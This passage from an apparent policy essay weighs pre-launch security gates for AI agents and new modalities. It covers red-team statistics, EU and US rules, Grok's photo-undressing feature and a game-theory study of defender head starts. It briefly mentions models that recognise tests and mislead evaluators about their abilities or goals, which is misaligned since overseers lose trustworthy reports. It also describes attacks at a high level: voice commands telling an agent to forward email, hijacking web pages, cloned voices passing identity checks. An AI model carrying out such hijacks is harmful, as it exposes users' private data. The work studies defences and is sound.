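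The forecast about effective mitigation uses the same 5% limit and six-month waiting period as the earlier cases. A version of Laplace's rule for waiting times gives a starting estimate. The 13 launches from companies other than Anthropic have together been observed for about 8,080 days without a success, and the 12 that are still open will add 2,484 days by 30 June. The probability of at least one success in that time is therefore 2,484 / (8,080 + 2,484), or about 24%. OpenAI made eight of the 12, so they are far from independent, which is a reason to lower the estimate, but GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of 2.87% on indirect injections is a reason to raise it.

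The registry forecast depends on a complete count of unique servers, made with Afsar's published method within a week of 30 June. If the registry grew at last summer's pace, it would have about 85,000 servers. The main risk to the forecast is that the registry's operators remove the many entries that do not work, which would improve security but lower the count.

In the robot demonstration, the attacker must use only words, images or sounds, not conventional hacking. The robot must physically carry out an action that it refuses when asked plainly, and its maker must supply the model that controls it. RoboPAIR achieved something similar in 2024 against a robot that used a language model as its planner, so the main doubt is whether researchers will get a suitable product in time.

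One exception to the pattern would prove little, but several in a row would show that it is breaking. If each consumer agent has a 65% chance of an attack in its first 30 days, three consecutive launches would go without one only about 4% of the time. Dots may be an early sign of a break, though nobody has searched thoroughly for attacks on it. For exposure, the clearest sign would be two companies' products withstanding adaptive attacks by outside testers for six months. For the attack surface as a whole, it would be a year when agents gain many more users and permissions but confirmed thefts through them stay flat. The pattern could also break for the worse if criminals begin to use new attacks on agents before researchers publish them.

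## Should a new modality have to pass a safety test before launch?

Someone will probably publish an attack on the next consumer agent within a month of its release. One response is a launch gate, which would keep an agent off the market until it passes a security test. Companies already test before launch, but they usually choose the tests, judge the results and set the release date themselves. A gate would specify the test and the required result in advance and give someone the power to stop the release.

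### What a gate would require

The company would start by listing every new way for outsiders to reach the product and every new thing the product can do. An assistant that listens and acts can hear its owner, other people in the room and the television, and it might be able to send email and buy things. A list like this might have prompted OpenAI to test GPT-4V against instructions planted in pictures.

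Outside testers would then attack the finished product, knowing how its defences work and redesigning any attack that failed. They would need enough time to do this, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers the most advanced models, gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The pass mark would limit both the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests that the product refuses. Without the second limit, a company could pass with a useless product, like the robot guardrail that blocked nine in ten safe requests.

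Testers will miss some attacks, so the company would also need a plan for fixing the flaws that surface later. The plan would name the people who receive reports, let them switch off one feature without withdrawing the whole product, and list the tests to repeat after each repair.

Finally, someone who is not responsible for the product's sales should have the authority to block a launch. The Commission's code similarly suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. Perplexity's testers warned the company before it launched Comet, but such warnings achieve little if nobody can delay the release.

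### A perfect score in 300 attempts

Suppose a company wants to release a voice-controlled agent that can read and send its owner's email. Testers stand near the device and play recordings of a stranger telling the agent to forward private messages. None of their 300 attempts succeeds.

If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

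The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attack carried by a television advert to 100,000 such agents would hijack about 1,000 inboxes.

The limit is higher if the attempts resemble one another. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios and tried each ten times. If r is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario, the 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as 300 / (1 + 9r) independent ones.

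| Correlation within a scenario | Equivalent independent attempts | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

A test with no successes can't be used to estimate r, so the gate's rules would have to set a value based on earlier products. At r = 0.5, the agent would narrowly fail to meet a 5% limit despite its perfect score. Fifty-nine independent scenarios, each tried once without a success, would be enough to meet that limit.

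Requiring zero successes would be too strict for a 5% limit. With 300 independent attempts, up to eight successes would still show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. Allowing none would also reject about one in four agents with a true rate of only 0.1%.

The testers would also give the agent 300 ordinary commands. If it wrongly refused 15 of them, its refusal rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

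### Staged releases and Voice Engine

No company is known to have used a gate with all these parts, but several have released a modality in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-4V to selected testers for six months and held back GPT-4o's native speech for more than four months. Anthropic first released Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers.

OpenAI was more cautious with Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It developed the model in late 2022 and announced it in March 2024, but gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. It also urged banks to stop using customers' voices to confirm their identity. A year after the announcement, OpenAI still had not released Voice Engine widely.

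OpenAI prevented misuse of Voice Engine by withholding it, but ElevenLabs and other companies were already selling voice cloning. In 2025, Reality Defender's staff used cloned voices to get past the identity check in OpenAI's Sora 2 app.

The protection these delays provided is hard to measure because nobody knows what would have happened without them. GPT-4V launched with better refusals, yet users published attacks on it within 19 days. During the delay to native speech, OpenAI built a classifier to stop the model from imitating users' voices, which solved that problem but did not prevent jailbreaks.

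Claude for Chrome is the best evidence that a staged release can help, because Anthropic made it much harder to attack before opening it to more subscribers. The small pilot also limited how many people any flaw could harm. But the benefit of a delay depends on how the company uses it. Perplexity released Comet with a weakness very similar to the one its testers had found.

### The EU code of practice

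The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that such models could spread. The Commission's code describes one way to comply, but developers may choose another, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The companies that signed it include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

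A company that signs the code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and its safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Independent outside testers must also evaluate the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the company cannot find qualified testers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that these standards go far beyond current industry practice.

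This is close to a launch gate, except that each company defines "acceptable" for itself. The company must justify its definition to the Commission's AI Office, but it does not need the office's approval before release.

A new modality can trigger another full assessment. The code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes the ability to process images, audio and video, to use a computer, and to control physical systems. A company must reassess a model if a change materially undermines the company's earlier reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The code gives access to additional tools as an example of such a change. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

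Most attacks published since 2023 would still fall outside the code's main concerns. Every company that signs must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Companies must also look for other risks, including those from privacy violations and sexual images made without consent. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. The theft of one person's email would not qualify, but a self-copying attack on millions of inboxes might.

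On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand access to a model and order a recall, but the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice".

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

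California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model, defined in the law as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report must list the model's languages, intended uses, restrictions and "modalities of output". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outsiders took part in them.

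The same duty applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Adding speech might therefore require a report from one company but not another. The report would have to list spoken output but not image input, because the law mentions only output modalities.

SB 53 sets no passing score for safety tests and doesn't require an official to approve a release. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that emptied one bank account would fall far below that threshold, though an attack that stole $101 from each of 10 million users could exceed it.

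In 2024, California considered a bill that came closer to requiring a safety test before launch. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have required safeguards subject to outside audit before release and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor vetoed it.

New York also weakened its rules. As first signed in December 2025, the RAISE Act prohibited releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces that prohibition with reporting rules almost identical to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

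From then on, large developers will also need a current disclosure statement on file with the state before they release a frontier model there. The statement covers the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, but not safety results. Companies that only build products on other developers' models are exempt (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This exempts many agent makers, even though much of an agent's risk comes from the accounts and tools its maker connects to the model.

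| Question | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen before release? | Full risk assessment | Published report, at the latest on release | Published report, at the latest on release, and a company disclosure statement |
| Does a new modality trigger it? | Yes, if it materially undermines the earlier assessment | Only if it makes the model "substantially modified" | Only if it makes the model "substantially modified" |
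| Who sets the pass mark? | The developer | No pass mark | No pass mark |
| Must outsiders test the model? | Yes, with exceptions | No, but large developers must disclose outsiders' role | No, but large developers must disclose outsiders' role |
| Must an official approve the release? | No | No | No |

Both state laws require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a company wrote a launch gate into its framework, the state could penalise it for ignoring the gate. That risk may discourage companies from committing to one.

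### Grok's image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, including by undressing them. Some of these people were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, estimates that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images were made and spread this way.

The UK regulator Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted image editing for all users late on 14 January, as Muvija M reported in *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). That was nine days after Ofcom's first contact, which is fast for a regulator, but the restriction did nothing about images people had already made and shared.

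In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting explicit images despite the restriction. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*. In October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom was still publishing updates on it. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December.

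A required safety test would probably have caught this problem, because a tester could have found it in an afternoon with a few photographs and some plain requests. But X may already have had a duty to check. Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess risks before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

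The UK duty relies on the company to do the assessment and on the regulator to find out later if it did not. A mandatory safety test would require the company to show its results before launch. This would matter most for a company that has little interest in running the test or acting on the results.

### What a gate could prevent

Many of the attacks since 2023 exploited weaknesses that somebody had already reported, such as leaks through image links. A required safety test before launch would at least make companies check for known problems.

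Companies could answer that they may know about a weakness without knowing how to fix it. Effective mitigations are so rare that a strict 5% limit might have kept most of these products off the market for years. But a product that fails with one set of permissions could pass with another. Comet, for example, might have failed with access to Gmail but passed as a browser that summarised pages without using the owner's accounts.

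Agents can also do things that nobody can undo, such as sending a private email to a stranger. Fixing the agent afterward protects only people who haven't yet been harmed. Anthropic's study of paid developers suggests that asking users to confirm such actions is a poor substitute for testing the agent first.

The company that chooses the launch date rarely bears most of the harm. Adults can reasonably accept some risk in return for a useful tool, and the subscribers in Anthropic's pilot could use published test results to help them decide. But an inbox also contains messages from people who never agreed to the risk, and someone whose photograph Grok altered may never have used X.

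### What a gate could miss or cost

Testers will miss some attacks, as Rehberger's quick success against Operator showed. A required safety test can still be worthwhile if it leads developers to block the attacks that a competent outsider can find in a month. Researchers would then have to look for attacks that are harder to find, and users would be safer in the meantime.

Passing could also make people overconfident. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a few laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled the evaluators about their abilities or goals. A better attacker can also make a result obsolete, as Anthropic found with Opus 5 on coding tasks. A pass should therefore list the attacker, permissions and number of attempts it covers, and expire after a few months, although some users would still notice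 only that the modality had passed.

Delaying a launch hurts people who would have benefited from the product. While OpenAI tested GPT-4V through Be My Eyes, blind people outside the test group had to wait for its image descriptions. Whether a required safety test is worthwhile can depend on how much harm the delay does.

A company that delays a launch for safety testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A legally required test would reduce this problem by applying to every company that sells in the same market, but it would do little about open models that people run themselves. That gap is serious for voice cloning but less so for agents that need access to email or bank accounts, because the companies that run those services could refuse to connect untested products.

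The most persuasive objection is that permissions matter more than modality. Anthropic added no new modality when it let Claude in Chrome act without a person approving every step, but the change made a successful hijacking more dangerous. Speech input for a chatbot without tools adds much less risk. A gate only for new modalities would miss an agent that gains access to a bank account, so a sensible gate would also apply when a product gains access to private data or can take a new kind of action.

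### When is an eight-week delay worth it?

Let V be the product's benefit per week and H the harm it would do per week without a gate, both in the same units. Suppose the gate delays the launch by eight weeks and then removes a share p of the harm for 26 weeks. It costs 8V and prevents 26pH, so it pays when

H/V > 8 / (26p)

If the gate removes half the harm, p is 0.5 and the threshold is 8/13, or about 0.62. The product's weekly harm would have to be at least 62% of its weekly benefit, which is a demanding condition for a product most people use without trouble.

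| Delay | Share of harm removed | Weeks of protection | Gate pays if H/V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 50% | 26 | 0.62 |
| 8 weeks | 25% | 26 | 1.23 |
| 8 weeks | 90% | 26 | 0.34 |
| 8 weeks | 50% | 8 | 2.00 |
| 2 weeks | 50% | 26 | 0.15 |

A value of 0.5 for p is plausible but optimistic. Anthropic's first safeguards for Claude for Chrome roughly halved the attack success rate. But harm may not fall in proportion, because attackers can switch to the attacks that still work. For Comet, the value of Perplexity's audit before launch may have been close to zero.

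The formula leaves out one benefit of waiting, which is that an unreleased product does no harm. If the eight weeks of delay also prevent eight weeks of harm, the condition becomes

H/V > 8 / (8 + 26p)

At p = 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 0.62 to 0.38.

H is an average, so it must include rare disasters. Suppose an agent provides $1 million of benefit a week and usually does little harm, but each week there is a 1% chance of an attack that costs users $100 million. The expected harm is also $1 million a week, so H/V is 1 and the gate is worthwhile under either formula. A forecaster who looked only at an ordinary week would conclude that the gate isn't worthwhile.

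Whether a safety test is worth the delay also depends on which function it delays. Grok's image editor had many harmless uses, but its ability to undress real people was harmful and had little or no benefit. xAI could have blocked that function and released the rest.

### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study a related decision, how long an AI company should let defenders use a new model before attackers can get it. In the game, the company first chooses the length of this head start. A defender then tries to find a software flaw and write, test and ship a patch, while an attacker tries to find the same flaw and build an exploit for it.

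Each side gets one attempt per week at its next step. If an attempt succeeds with probability κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average. The paper's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview give these average times for a single flaw:

- Attacker with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks
- Defender with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks
- Attacker with the older Claude Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks

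If both sides get the new AI system at once, the attacker is usually ready first because the defender has more steps to complete. If only the defender has it, the defender usually finishes before the attacker. Users then still have to install the patch, which takes another nine weeks under the model's assumptions.

In Landolt and colleagues' model, the company's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When they varied their estimates, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of simulations. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

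The 24-week figure is fragile. The best head start drops to 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two. The success probabilities came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues also chose a cost of delay from the range in which an intermediate head start is best.

Their model also concerns AI that finds flaws in other people's software, so it cannot show how long to hold back a speech feature or a browser agent. Its more useful result is that withholding an AI model from everyone gives defenders no advantage. A company that delays a new modality without letting outside testers attack it may similarly gain little by waiting.

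### Alternatives to a gate

Staged access lets a company learn from real users while few people are exposed. The Commission's code lists it as an example of a safety measure. Its drawbacks can be almost as great as those of a full delay, because most people still have to wait. A small pilot also may not attract the attackers who would target a popular product. Staged access works best when the company decides in advance what result will allow the next expansion.

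Restrictive defaults sacrifice less benefit than delaying the whole launch. Suppose a company releases an agent on time but withholds its riskiest permission for eight weeks, and the product keeps 80% of its benefit. Users then lose the equivalent of 1.6 weeks of benefit instead of eight. If the restriction and later testing together prevent as much harm as the gate, the threshold for H/V falls from 0.62 to 0.12. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode shows that a company can limit what an agent may send out, but the mode is optional, and people who don't know about the risk are unlikely to switch it on.

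Liability makes companies pay for harm they cause, which gives them a reason to test even where no rule requires it. But lawsuits are slow, and a victim may struggle to prove that a particular web page hijacked an agent. The RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue over violations. Liability also deters a company less if it expects to be bankrupt or far richer by the time a court decides.

Companies need to patch flaws quickly whatever else they do, because every kind of test misses something. If a flaw exposes data slowly or affects few people, a quick repair may be better than an eight-week delay. But a patch doesn't help someone who has already lost money or private photographs, so the case for requiring a safety test before launch is strongest for products that can cause such losses on their first day.
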